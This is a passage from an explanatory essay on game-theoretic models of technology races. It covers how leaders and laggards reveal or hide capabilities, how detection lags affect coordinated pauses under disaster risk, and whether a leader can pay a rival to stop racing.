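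Hiding strength is also dangerous. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, model states that can shift the balance of power by investing in weapons. If everyone can see the decision to invest, the threat of a preventive war deters it, and peace prevails. If a state can invest without detection, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. They know this, so they may strike even without conclusive evidence that it is arming. So although secrecy might protect a leader that is arming, it also puts a leader that isn't at risk of attack.

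*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) identifies a benefit of such uncertainty. It considers a small power that may have developed weapons of mass destruction and can refuse to let a big power inspect it. The resulting doubt partly substitutes for real weapons, so the small power has less reason to acquire them. But the big power has to act without knowing the truth and can make serious mistakes. A laggard in a race might likewise find it easier to keep its capabilities ambiguous than to catch up.

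### When revealing strength provokes the rival

So far, the laggard has mostly had to choose between racing and stopping. In many economic models of contests, each side instead chooses how much effort to put in, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the leader puts in 30 units of effort and the laggard puts in 10, the laggard has a one in four chance of winning. Neither side gets its effort back, whether it wins or loses.

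In these contests, a player works hardest against an opponent of equal strength, because extra effort makes little difference against a much stronger opponent and isn't needed to beat a much weaker one. A player that reveals its strength can therefore discourage its rival or provoke it.

Epstein and Mealem (2013), in *Who gains from information asymmetry?*, work out which of these will happen when only one player has private information. This informed player is either weak or strong. Each unit of its effort counts as e units, where e has a low value, e_L, if the player is weak and a high value, e_H, if it is strong. Each unit of its rival's effort counts as 1. If the rival knows e, both players make an effort of

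V × e / (1 + e)²,

where V is the value of the prize. This is highest when e is 1. If the rival doesn't know e, its effort falls between the levels it would choose against a weak player and a strong one.

The strong player wants its rival to know its strength only if e_H × e_L is greater than 1. For a prize of 100 and even odds that the informed player is weak or strong, the formulas give these efforts by the rival:

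| e if strong | e if weak | Rival knows the player is strong | Rival is unsure | Rival knows the player is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 16.0 | 20.3 | 22.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 22.2 |

When e_H is 4, the strong player is so far ahead that its rival makes less effort after learning the truth. When e_H is only 1.5, the rival learns that the contest is close and tries harder, so the strong player would prefer to seem weak.

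In the model, a clear leader has no incentive to hide its strength. If the laggard knows that it is behind and is unsure only by how much, both values of e are above 1, and so is their product. A leader that is further ahead than the laggard thinks then gains by revealing its strength. The incentive to hide it arises only if the laggard thinks that it may be level or ahead.

Epstein and Mealem also let the informed player make a declaration before the contest. If the player can only tell the truth or say nothing, the rival always learns the player's strength. When e_H is 4, a strong player reveals its strength, so the rival infers that a silent player is weak. When e_H is 1.5, the weak player wants its rival to know the truth, and the rival takes silence as a sign of strength. If the player can lie, no equilibrium exists in which the rival learns the player's strength from the declaration.

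Ewerhart and Lareida extend the result about truthful disclosure to contests in which both sides have private information. If one side is clearly the favourite, all the verifiable information comes out. The strongest type of favourite discloses to discourage the underdog, and the weakest type of underdog discloses hoping that the favourite will relax. Full disclosure can fail if the two sides might be too similar in strength. If only one side has private information, full disclosure doesn't require a clear favourite.

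According to an earlier version of that paper, by Ewerhart and Grünseis, full disclosure can leave both sides worse off on average than they would have been without it, even though each discloses for its own benefit. The main conclusion also reverses in contests without luck, where the greater effort always wins. There is therefore less reason to expect voluntary disclosure in a race with very high decisiveness.

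### When only an exceptional leader shows off

Providing evidence takes no effort in these models. *Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak 2018) considers a newcomer that has to spend effort to reveal its talent. Everyone knows the incumbent's talent, but only the newcomer knows its own. Before the contest, the newcomer can put effort into a display that does nothing to help it win. Each unit of effort in the contest, and each unit of display, is less of a burden for a more talented newcomer.

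They illustrate the choice with a mystery swimmer about to race high-school athletes. If he is Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion long past his prime, he should keep his identity secret, because the others would train harder if they knew. If he is Michael Phelps, he should leak it, because they would see little point in training.

Suppose the newcomer's cost of effort is either 1 (talented) or 2. In equilibrium, a talented newcomer reveals its talent only if the incumbent's cost is above the geometric mean of the two, √(1 × 2), or about 1.41. If the incumbent's cost is 1.3, the talented newcomer is better but keeps quiet, because revealing its talent would make the incumbent try harder. If the incumbent's cost is 1.8, the newcomer reveals its talent because its advantage is large enough to discourage the incumbent.

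In the model, a costly signal can also work even though an untalented newcomer gains slightly more from being thought talented than a talented one does. With a prize of 100 and an incumbent whose cost is 1.8, the gains are about 2.1 for the untalented newcomer and about 1.9 for the talented one. A display that costs the talented newcomer 1.1 would cost the untalented one twice as much, 2.2, which is more than it would gain, so only the talented newcomer makes the display. A factor of two is enough here because both types gain almost equally from the incumbent's reaction. In the opening example, where the laggard leaves the race, the factor had to be at least four.

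Showing off also helps the incumbent, which would otherwise waste effort on a contest it would probably lose. Denter and colleagues find that if the incumbent could set how talented newcomers must be before they reveal themselves, it would choose the same threshold that arises in equilibrium. Total effort falls when newcomers show off, which is bad for a school that wants all its pupils to work hard but good for anyone who wants to make a race less intense.

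A real demonstration may also advance the leader's research. In the model with two types of newcomer, the results hold as long as less than two-thirds of the effort spent on the demonstration carries over into the contest. Above that share, a talented newcomer has another reason to demonstrate, because early effort commits it to competing hard and can discourage the incumbent, just as evidence of talent can.

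### Deciding what to reveal in advance

A government may have to choose how open its research programme will be before it knows how well the research will go, and this can change its preference. In one of Epstein and Mealem's examples, e is equally likely to be 0.5 or 100. A player that turned out to be strong would want its rival to know. But before learning its strength, the player expects to gain 57% of the prize if the rival stays unsure and only 55% if the rival finds out. *Spying in Contests* (Chen, 2017) finds that even when two players can each agree beforehand to give the other a signal of how much they value the prize, every equilibrium involves some non-disclosure.

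A leader could gain more by committing to an imperfect test than by revealing the truth. In the opening example, when the laggard thinks the two gaps equally likely, revealing the truth raises the leader's chance of winning only from 75% to 80%. Suppose the leader instead agrees to let an outside examiner publish its result on a test. The leader always passes if it is far ahead, and passes just under half the time if it is barely ahead. After a pass, the laggard is slightly more than two-thirds sure that the gap is large, which is just enough to make it stop. The leader now wins almost 90% of the time. The laggard hardly benefits from the test, because after a pass it is nearly indifferent between racing and stopping.

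*Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) studies disclosure in a model where two sides spread their resources over several battlefields, and whichever side puts more into a battlefield wins it. One side has either a high or a low budget, and only that side knows which. It commits in advance to a rule for signalling its budget, and the rival, knowing the rule, then decides how much to invest. Paarporn and Brown assume that a side with a high budget always signals "high", so the rule determines how often a side with a low budget also signals "high".

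Suppose the budget is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.5, and each unit of investment costs the rival half the total prize. Without a signal, the first side expects to win 46% of the prize. If its signals are always honest, it expects 68%. If it also signals "high" 40% of the time when its budget is low, it expects 81%. If it bluffed more often than that, the rival would start to invest after a "high" signal.

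These gains depend on how expensive it is for the rival to compete. With the same budgets, signalling makes no difference if a unit of investment costs less than about 42% of the prize, because no signal can then make the rival invest less. It also makes no difference above about 59%, because the rival would stay out anyway. Between those limits, the payoff almost doubles in the model's most favourable cases. Small changes in the rival's costs or beliefs can sharply change what it does, so a leader that misjudged them could choose the wrong rule.

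The leader must also be unable to change the rule later. If it could see the result of the examiner's test before deciding whether to publish a pass, it would publish one whatever the result, and the laggard would have no reason to pay attention.

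## What changes when information arrives during the race?

In the examples so far, the leader reveals something once and the laggard then decides whether to race. In most races, both sides keep learning after they start. A firm may change its plans when its rival announces a breakthrough, halts, or says nothing for months.

### What a rival's silence means

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies a patent race in which two firms improve their inventions in secret. Improvements arrive at random and vary in size. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, which leaves its rival worse off. Until then, each firm knows only that the other hasn't filed.

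Suppose each firm makes one improvement a year on average. The chance that the rival has made at least one is 22% after three months and 86% after two years. These figures are slightly too high, because a rival with a very valuable invention would already have patented it. Even so, a firm whose rival has not patented has more reason to worry as time passes. In equilibrium, each firm patents once its invention reaches a certain value, and that value falls the longer neither firm patents.

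If firms could see each other's progress, they would file earlier, with less developed inventions. Each would try to file just before its rival, and the rival would expect this and file earlier still. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that, under fairly general conditions, the race ends sooner on average when progress is public. In a race for a dangerous technology, filing early would correspond to releasing a system before it is ready, so publishing progress could make matters worse when both sides have something they could release. A laggard with nothing to release can't respond this way.

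Silence is harder to interpret if a firm doesn't know whether it has a rival at all. In *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012), two competitors enter at random, secret times, and each learns that the other exists only when the other moves and ends the game. The intensity of competition in this model doesn't simply rise or fall over time.

### When a breakthrough discourages the laggard

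A public breakthrough can have two opposite effects on a laggard. It shows that the laggard is behind, but it may also show that the technology is possible. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, call these the competition effect and the encouragement effect. In their model, two participants must complete a first stage, which may turn out to be impossible, and then a second. Once one of them has completed the first stage, the other stays in only if the prize is at least

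(c / μ) × (1 + (2μ + r) / λ),

where c is the cost of research per year, λ and μ are the average number of times per year that a participant would complete the first and second stages, and r is the discount rate.

Suppose research costs 10 a year, the first stage takes one year on average, the second takes two, and nobody discounts the future. The leader continues to the second stage if the prize is at least 20, but the laggard needs a prize of at least 40. Catching up would cost the laggard 10 on average. It would then have an even chance of winning, and would expect to pay another 10 because the two would take a year on average to produce a winner. The leader's announcement therefore makes the laggard quit if the prize is 35, but not if it is 50. At 50, the announcement keeps the laggard in the race if it had been about to quit because it doubted that the technology was possible.

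When results are public, each participant also learns from its rival's failed attempts as well as its own, so both lose faith in the project sooner. Bimpikis and colleagues find that an organiser who wants the innovation can do better by withholding news of progress for an initial period. *Dynamic Development Contests* considers an organiser that wants results quickly but can't afford a large enough reward. The organiser's best policy is to disclose each change in the state of the competition with a probability that stays the same or rises over time. A party that wanted the race to end would have the opposite aim, and might do well to publish its failures immediately.

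### What a visible halt reveals

A rival that quits also reveals something about what it knew. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms that each have private evidence about whether a line of research is promising, and see only whether the other is still working on it. While the rival stays in, a firm can assume that the rival's evidence is reasonably good. When the rival quits, the firm learns that the evidence was worse than it had assumed. The firm may then quit immediately and wish it had left earlier, even if its costs and potential rewards are quite different from its rival's. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

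A leader's halt could make a laggard quit in the same way, but only if the laggard takes it as bad news about the technology. If the laggard thinks the leader has run out of money, it will think its own chance of winning has improved.

### When both sides face the same disaster

The leader might also halt because the technology is becoming dangerous. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite this remark and ask why firms that would prefer to stop together might still fail to.

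In their model, two firms start level and advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. This risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and disappears once both have stopped.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Neither will then go past the point where the risk equals a firm's proportional gain in profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped level with it. Beyond that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. Each firm therefore knows that it can stop without being left behind, because its rival will see this and stop as well.

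This upper limit can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, further development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30% a year through better technology and, when the firms are level, another 50% through a larger market share. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. It reaches 80% after about three and a half years, which is the upper limit. By then there is a 78% chance that the disaster has already happened. If market share didn't depend on who was ahead, both firms would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster.

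### When the rival learns of a stop too late

Next, suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and the risk of disaster continues.

To study this delay, Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which both firms would already do best to stop together. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, b the rate at which its rival's development lowers them, r the discount rate and h the risk. Never stopping is an equilibrium if the average detection lag is longer than

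(h − a + b) / (r × a).

With a = 0.5, b = 0.25, r = 0.1 and h = 1, this is 15 years. At shorter lags, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may continue somewhat past the point where they would stop with instant detection. The faster the detection, the less they overshoot.

The limit is so long because racing is very dangerous in this example. A risk of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If both firms stop at once, each expects profits worth 10 times its current annual profit, compared with only 1.18 times if neither ever stops. A firm that stops while its rival races forever expects 0.74 times its current annual profit, which is 0.44 less than if it had also raced forever.

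### Why better monitoring can make things worse

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh allow for a small or large chance that the rival is a "crazy type" that races forever whatever happens. A government convinced the technology was safe might behave the same way, so evidence about the danger could matter as much here as evidence about the gap.

The firms can avoid disaster in two ways. They can both stop at the outset, each trusting the other to do the same, or one can stop first and hope the other follows once it finds out. The table shows how confident a firm must be that its rival is willing to stop, using the same numbers as before. The payoffs are multiples of current annual profit.

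| Average detection lag | Payoff from stopping first if the rival is willing to follow | Payoff from waiting for news if the rival has already stopped | Trust needed for both to stop at the outset | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 6.3 | 8.1 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Faster detection makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it makes stopping at the outset harder, because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Waiting for confirmation is much less dangerous with a detection lag of six months than with a lag of three years, which is long enough that a disaster probably comes before the confirmation.

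Suppose each firm thinks there is a one in twelve chance that the other is willing to stop.

- With a lag of three years, waiting for confirmation loses 10 − 4.6 = 5.4 if the rival has stopped, and saves 0.44 if it never will. The expected loss is 5.4/12 = 0.45 and the expected saving is 0.44 × 11/12 = 0.40, so both can stop at the outset.
- With a lag of one year, waiting loses only 3.1 if the rival has stopped. The expected loss falls to 0.26, so each firm would rather wait, and the agreement to stop at the outset fails. Stopping first isn't worthwhile either, because the expected gain from being followed is only (4.7 − 1.18)/12 = 0.29.
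- With a lag of six months, the expected gain from being followed is 0.42, which is just enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

At this level of trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the average detection lag is between about 7 and 27 months. Shortening the lag from three years to one would therefore remove the only safe outcome.

Fudenberg and Koh divide levels of trust into three ranges. When trust is low, neither way of stopping works, and the firms race until the disaster happens. When it is intermediate, both stopping at the outset and never stopping are equilibria. This range exists only at longer lags, and in the example it is gone once the lag is down to a year. When trust is high enough to make stopping first worthwhile, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most the square of a ratio: the odds of a willing rival needed to stop first, divided by the actual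 odds. With a three-year lag and even odds that the rival is willing, this limit is 10%. In the six-month case above, trust is only just high enough, so the limit is 89%.

Monitoring can't fully replace trust. Even with instant detection, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium if each puts the chance that the other is willing to stop below 4.7%. These thresholds are low only because the example is so dangerous. If the risk were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm facing a one-year detection lag would stop first only if it put that chance at about 25% or more.

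### When firms can slow down and speed up again

A real developer that halts can usually start again. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their upper limit does not hold in that case, because firms could threaten to resume. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, their paper from two months later, lets firms change speed at any time. It also models progress in safety as a threshold that rises at a fixed fraction, v, of the firms' maximum speed. Disaster is possible only while the most advanced technology is above the threshold, so the risk continues during a pause until safety catches up.

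The firms' choices depend on how large this risk is. Suppose it is a constant h whenever the leading technology is above the threshold, and let a and b mean the same as before. If both firms start at the threshold, they can either race or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does.

- If h is below (1 − v) × (a − b), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- If h is between (1 − v) × (a − b) and (1 − v) × a, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
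- If h is above (1 − v) × a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the circumstances isn't.

When a is 0.2, b is 0.1 and v is 0.5, the limits are 5% and 10% a year. Below 5%, the firms have no coordination problem, because each does better if both race than if both pace. The firms ignore harm to everyone else, so a risk that is unacceptable to the public could easily fall in this range. If safety advanced at three-quarters of the maximum speed, the limits would fall to 2.5% and 5%, making restraint possible at lower levels of risk. When the risk varies with the distance above the threshold, the paper replaces h with the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

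### Why the leader slows down and the laggard doesn't

Under most proposals to end a race, the laggard stops. In the pacing strategy of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the laggard keeps racing at full speed and the leader may slow down or pause until the laggard catches up, after which they pace themselves together.

In this model, only the most advanced technology creates risk, so stopping a laggard would not directly make anyone safer. A laggard that catches up shortens the time the leader must hold back before the two can pace themselves together, which makes the leader more willing to hold back. The leader gives up its lead in return for a safer future, much as it might give up money in a transfer.

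The leader won't slow down if its lead is too large. In the example above, with a risk of 6% a year and a discount rate of 0.3, a leader at the safety threshold slows down only if the laggard trails by less than about five months of full-speed development. Otherwise it does better to keep its lead and race forever. With a risk of 9%, it will give up a lead of almost three years. A larger lead therefore makes the leader less willing to hold back here, although proof of a very large lead might discourage a laggard that could quit.

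This result depends on the laggard being harmless until it catches up. If the laggard takes greater risks than the leader, as in the models of Emery-Xu et al. and Stafford et al., letting it race could be dangerous.

### How hidden capabilities make restraint harder

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is hidden from the rival and brings neither profit nor risk. A firm can therefore race in secret for a period of L and build a lead of (1 − v) × L before its rival can react.

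Each firm paces itself as long as it sees no sign that the other has sped up, and otherwise races forever. In the middle range of risk, this works only if secret racing is worth no more than pacing. With constant risk, the condition is

(1 − e^(−kL)) / k + e^(−kL) / (k + (1 − v) × b) ≤ 1 / (r − v × (a − b)),

where k = r − a + v × b + h. The left side rises with L, so there is a longest lag at which pacing can survive. In the same example, it is about 10 months when the risk is 6% a year, two years when it is 7%, and six years when it is 9%. Below 5%, no lag is short enough. Above 10%, the firms can pace themselves whatever the lag, because the danger alone is enough to deter each of them from racing.

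A short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. The paper suggests that an outside evaluator working inside each firm could shorten the lag by reporting on systems before their release. Inspection can also expose secrets, which is a separate problem. Faster detection never hurts here, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, but this model also assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. The assumption that hidden systems carry no risk is optimistic, because a firm could cause a disaster by using an advanced system internally before releasing it.

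### Choosing what to reveal, and paying a rival to stop

In both papers, news of a rival's actions arrives at a speed that neither firm controls. A firm can't announce, prove or fake a stop, though it would have good reason to reveal a real one immediately if it wanted its rival to stop too, or to pretend it had stopped if it was secretly continuing. The organiser in Bimpikis and colleagues' model chooses what to reveal, but it isn't a competitor.

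Development also has no direct cost in either paper, so a laggard never quits to save money, which was its only reason to quit in the opening example. Each firm knows the gap at the start, so no firm needs to prove it.

The model also doesn't allow either firm to pay the other. A small payment could make a firm willing to stop first in the case above, with a one-year lag and a one in twelve chance that the rival is willing to stop. Stopping first is worth 1.07 times annual profit on average, and racing forever is worth 1.18, so about six weeks' profit would cover the difference. The firm couldn't take the money and then resume racing, because stopping is permanent in the model.

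## Can the leader pay the laggard to stop?

A laggard that takes money to stop racing can usually start again. The leader knows this before it pays, so a deal can fail even when both sides want it.

### The price of an exit

In the opening example, where the gap is small, any payment between 20 and 40 leaves both sides better off. A payment of 30 gives the laggard 30 instead of an expected 20 and leaves the leader with 70 instead of an expected 60. The range is 20 wide because racing costs the laggard 20.

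If that cost were only 1, the price would have to fall between 39 and 40. Higher stakes raise the price without widening the range of acceptable prices. If each side would lose so much from defeat that the stakes were 1,000 instead of 100, the price would have to fall between 380 and 400. A small disagreement about the laggard's chance of winning could then rule out a deal. If the laggard put that chance at 0.43 and the leader put it at 0.4, the laggard would demand at least 410 and the leader would pay no more than 400. At the original stakes, the same disagreement would still allow any price between 23 and 40.

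### Paying too early or too late

A laggard paid 30 in advance can still race, and racing would bring its expected total to 50. The leader would then expect 60 − 30 = 30, half of what it would expect without paying, so it won't make the offer.

The leader could instead promise to pay 30 after the laggard has stopped racing for a few years. By then the gap may be so large that the laggard can no longer threaten the leader, and the leader has no reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it keeps racing. Both cases are examples of the commitment problem that Fearon described in 1995.

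### Counting back from the last instalment

Paying in instalments doesn't solve both problems if the payments have a fixed end, even though neither side has to trust the other with the whole amount. Suppose the leader agrees to pay 3 a year for ten years, and racing would still be worth 20 to the laggard at the end. In the tenth year, the laggard has no further payments to wait for, so it would take the 3 and race. The leader expects this and won't pay in the tenth year. The laggard then has nothing to wait for in the ninth year either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the leader pays nothing in the first year and the laggard races immediately.

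*Threats without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 1996) shows that payment can't stop any threat that the threatening party would benefit from carrying out, if the number of periods is finite and the threat can be carried out only once. If there is no last period, a stream of payments can work, because the threatening party would lose the future payments by acting.

A technology race has to end, but the rivals may not know when. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the leader gets too far ahead to catch, which ends both the laggard's threat and the payments. Until then, racing is worth 20 to the laggard, and the laggard's exit is worth 40 to the leader. If the leader pays p a year, a laggard that has just received an instalment can expect another 9p by waiting, so it waits if p is at least about 2.2. The leader expects to pay 10p in total, so the deal is worthwhile for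 it if p is at most 4.

If the leader has a 50% chance each year of pulling out of reach, the laggard needs at least 20 a year and the leader will pay at most 20. Above 50%, no annual payment satisfies both sides. More frequent instalments help because the leader is less likely to pull away between payments. At 50% a year, quarterly payments of between about 3.8 and 6.4 would satisfy both sides.

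Slow progress by the leader can therefore keep instalments going, provided the laggard's threat doesn't fade on a predictable schedule. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning falls by five percentage points each year it stands still. After four years that chance is down to 0.2 and racing is worth nothing. Both sides can count back from that date, just as they could from a final instalment, so the laggard races at once.

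Payments can also continue if the laggard's research keeps harming the leader and benefiting the laggard. With by-products worth 15, racing is worth 5 to the laggard even when the gap is large, and the laggard's exit is still worth 10 to the leader. A price between 5 and 10 therefore always suits both. If the laggard's careless testing also endangered the leader, the leader would pay more.

### When racing would hurt the laggard too

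Without the by-products, a laggard that is far behind would lose 10 by racing, so its threat to race isn't credible. Shavell and Spier find that such a threat can't extract any money, even if the game never ends.

*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) shows how a threatening party can get around this by taking small risks instead of carrying out the whole threat. In the paper's example, Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London, had copies of Louis XV's secret correspondence about plans to invade Britain. Publishing it would have ruined him as well as embarrassed the king, so the French court ignored his demands. He then published a pamphlet with a few extracts and vague hints about the rest, and the court gave him an allowance and let him stay in England.

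A laggard might do something similar by reopening part of its programme. Suppose this has a 10% chance of setting off a full race that neither side can stop. The laggard's expected loss is 1, so the step is worthwhile if it has a 90% chance of restoring payments worth at least 1.1. The leader would lose 10 from a full race and might pay almost that much to prevent one. Schwarz and Sonin stress that their model has many equilibria, including some in which war occasionally breaks out.

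### Conceding a little at a time

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models a case in which, unlike in these examples, a payment makes the laggard stronger. Two states divide territory, and the share each holds in one period determines its chance of winning a war in the next. In each period, one state proposes a new division and the other either accepts it or fights.

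A state that gives up land becomes weaker and can expect further demands, yet the two don't go to war. The state making the demands asks for just little enough that the other would rather concede than fight. In the simplest version, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, each demand takes an extra share of

c × (1 − δ)²,

where c is the other state's cost of war and δ is the weight that both states put on the next period relative to this one. If the war would cost as much as one year of holding all the land is worth, and δ is 0.9 a year, the demand is for 1% of the land each year. A state that starts with half the land disappears after 50 years without a war.

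Other outcomes are possible, depending on how much a change in territory affects the odds of winning. If each percentage point of land changes the chance of winning by half a point, the concessions stop when the demanding state has 70% of the land. If it changes the chance by two points, a demanding state that starts with more than 40% of the land ends up with all of it, while one that starts with less has to give away nearly all it has. This sensitivity is close to decisiveness in the race models.

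Fearon needs three conditions to rule out war. Neither state can like gambling, they must be able to divide the territory as finely as they like, and each side's odds of winning a war must change smoothly as land changes hands. If crossing a river would give one state a sudden advantage, the other may fight to stop it from crossing. Powell (2006) cites Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis as an example of bargaining over something that affects future bargaining power.

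In a technology race, the laggard loses bargaining power when it doesn't race. If its chance of winning falls by five points a year, the leader could pay it 5 for each year of restraint, for a total of 20 over four years. This works only if a laggard that races forfeits that year's payment. Fearon's model has this feature, because a state that fights doesn't receive the other side's latest offer. Real payments would need something like escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the year is over.

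If one breakthrough by the leader would cut the laggard's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.2, the laggard can't give up its threat gradually in return for a series of small payments. It needs the full payment of 20 before the breakthrough, and whichever side acts first can lose the whole amount. Races for technologies that arrive in jumps therefore fit Fearon's third condition badly.

Schwarz and Sonin also consider payments that strengthen the recipient when a weaker country pays a stronger one not to attack. In one of their examples, a war would at first give the stronger country 1 a year. Each payment increases what it could win, so its demands rise, but they level off at about 1.6 a year and peace lasts. In another, fighting would always get the stronger country 2 a year more than it currently receives, so its demands never level off. If each further loss also hurts the weaker country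 more than the last, the weaker country does better to fight early, while it is still relatively strong.

A leader that pays in cash risks strengthening the laggard if the laggard can spend the money on research. Technology may strengthen the laggard more directly, or it may be easier than cash to provide in a form that doesn't strengthen it.

### When a single payment is enough

Beviá and Corchón (2009), in *Peace agreements without commitment*, describe a case in which a single advance payment can prevent a war, even though the recipient remains free to attack. A rich country and a poor one first decide whether to transfer anything. Either can then declare war. If one does, both choose how much to spend on it, and the winner takes everything that is left.

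For example, suppose the rich country has 90 and the poor one has 10, each country's chance of winning equals its share of total war spending, and war destroys half of what they spend. The poor country would spend all 10 and the rich one about 35. The poor country would then have a 22% chance of winning the roughly 78 left after the war. That chance is worth 17 on average, more than the 10 it has, so it attacks.

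If the rich country first hands over 12.2, the poor country has 22.2. It could now fight harder, but a war would be worth 22.2 to it, the same as what it already has, so it gains nothing by attacking. The rich country keeps 77.8, more than the 60 it would expect from a war. The payment works because the poor country then has more to lose and less to win. Schwarz and Sonin mention a legend in which the citizens of Rome gave Attila all their gold, after which he had less reason to conquer the city.

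Neither effect is present in the opening example. The prize is the technology, which is worth as much after the payment as before, and a laggard that loses the race keeps the money. Suppose instead that the winner would also seize whatever the leader had paid. With a payment of T, racing would be worth 0.4 × (100 + T) − 20 to the laggard, which is no more than T once T reaches 33.3. Since the leader is willing to pay up to 40, a single advance payment could work. This assumption might fit two states fighting for dominance, but a firm that loses a race for a new product keeps its money.

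Beviá and Corchón find that, when each country's chance of winning is proportional to its spending, a transfer can prevent war whenever the poor country has at least 2.9% of the combined resources. Below that, the necessary transfer may be more than the rich country is willing to give. To get a rough idea of how much transfers help, they treat all levels of inequality and all costs of war as equally likely. War then breaks out in 39% of cases without transfers and in under 5% with them. These percentages are shares of the model's cases and don't show how often real payments would succeed.

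Transfers fail in the model when war destroys very little and each country's odds of winning aren't proportional to its spending. If chance matters a great deal, the poor country attacks no matter how much the rich one is willing to pay. If a small advantage in spending matters a great deal, the rich country attacks. A race that destroys little and has high decisiveness is therefore a bad candidate for a payment, as the narrow range of prices in the first example also suggests.

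Beviá and Corchón also point out that transfers are useless if one country can agree to peace, secretly raise an army and win without losses. Secret research that goes undetected for a long time comes close to this. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* models a dispute over only part of what two parties produce. It finds that transfers without commitment improve the prospects for peace only under certain conditions.

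### A threat with a long life

Nuclear weapons programmes are a closer comparison than wars over territory, because the recipient gives up a technology. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that wants to prevent it. If building is too expensive, or if the rival could credibly threaten a preventive war, the state doesn't build and the rival needn't offer anything. Otherwise, the rival can offer continuing concessions. According to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements*, the state is willing to keep such a deal because it gets a better outcome in every period and avoids the cost of building.

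The bargain fails if the state expects to lose its leverage. Suppose the rival can't credibly threaten a preventive war today but will be able to later. The state then has to build now, because it won't receive concessions once the threat is credible. Spaniel uses this argument to explain why the Soviet Union built the bomb while the United States was still exhausted by the Second World War.

A laggard in a winner-takes-all race faces the same pressure but usually has less time. A state can build its first nuclear weapon decades after its rival did and still gain from it, so its threat to build may last long. If the first party to develop a technology can stop everyone else from using it, the laggard's threat ends when the leader finishes. Spaniel's results therefore apply best to technologies that remain valuable to whoever develops them second.

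### How laggards can exaggerate

Suppose the laggard knows the size of the gap and the leader doesn't. If the gap is large, the laggard will quit without a payment, because it would lose 10 by racing. But it has an incentive to say that the gap is small and ask for 20.

If the leader pays 20 to any laggard that asks, it is left with 80. If it refuses, it expects 60 when the gap is small and 100 when the gap is large. Paying is worthwhile only if the chance of a small gap is at least 50%. If the chance is 40%, the leader refuses, and a laggard that is close behind will race, even though both would have gained from a deal. The laggard could try to prove how far it has come, but it would face the same problems as a leader trying to prove its lead.

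The laggard could also make real progress just to demand a larger payment. If the two sides usually settle on 30, a laggard that is far behind would spend up to 30 on research to get close enough to ask for it, so the payment would encourage the wasteful research it was meant to prevent.

The leader may be just as unsure about the laggard's aims. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, considers Britain in the 1930s, a declining power that did not know what a rising one wanted. The declining state would rather meet the rising state's demands than fight if those demands are limited. If they are unlimited, it would rather fight, and soon, because it is getting weaker.

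Small early payments can limit the damage from misjudging the laggard. Suppose one kind of laggard would stop for 25, while another would take any money and keep racing. If the leader pays all 25 at once, it gains 15 from the first kind and loses 25 to the second, so it needs to be 62.5% sure it is dealing with the first kind to break even. If it pays 5 and holds back the other 20 until it has seen the laggard stop, it needs to be only 25% sure, though the laggard now has to trust the leader to pay the rest.

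An ambitious laggard might pass this test by stopping only until it had received the full amount. Waiting for the result is also more dangerous when the leader's lead is shrinking, which is the case closest to Powell's model.

### New entrants and repeated demands

A leader that pays one laggard to stop may attract others seeking payment. Paying 30 leaves the leader with 70, compared with the 60 it expected from racing. If news of the payment attracts a second rival that also has to be paid 30, the leader is left with 40. It would have done better to race the first laggard, assuming the second would then have stayed away. Drug companies that pay makers of generic copies to stay off the market run the same risk.

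The original laggard may also demand another payment. The leader could try to prevent both problems by building a reputation for refusing. In this example, refusing the first demand loses the leader 10, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a one in three chance of preventing another demand for 30.

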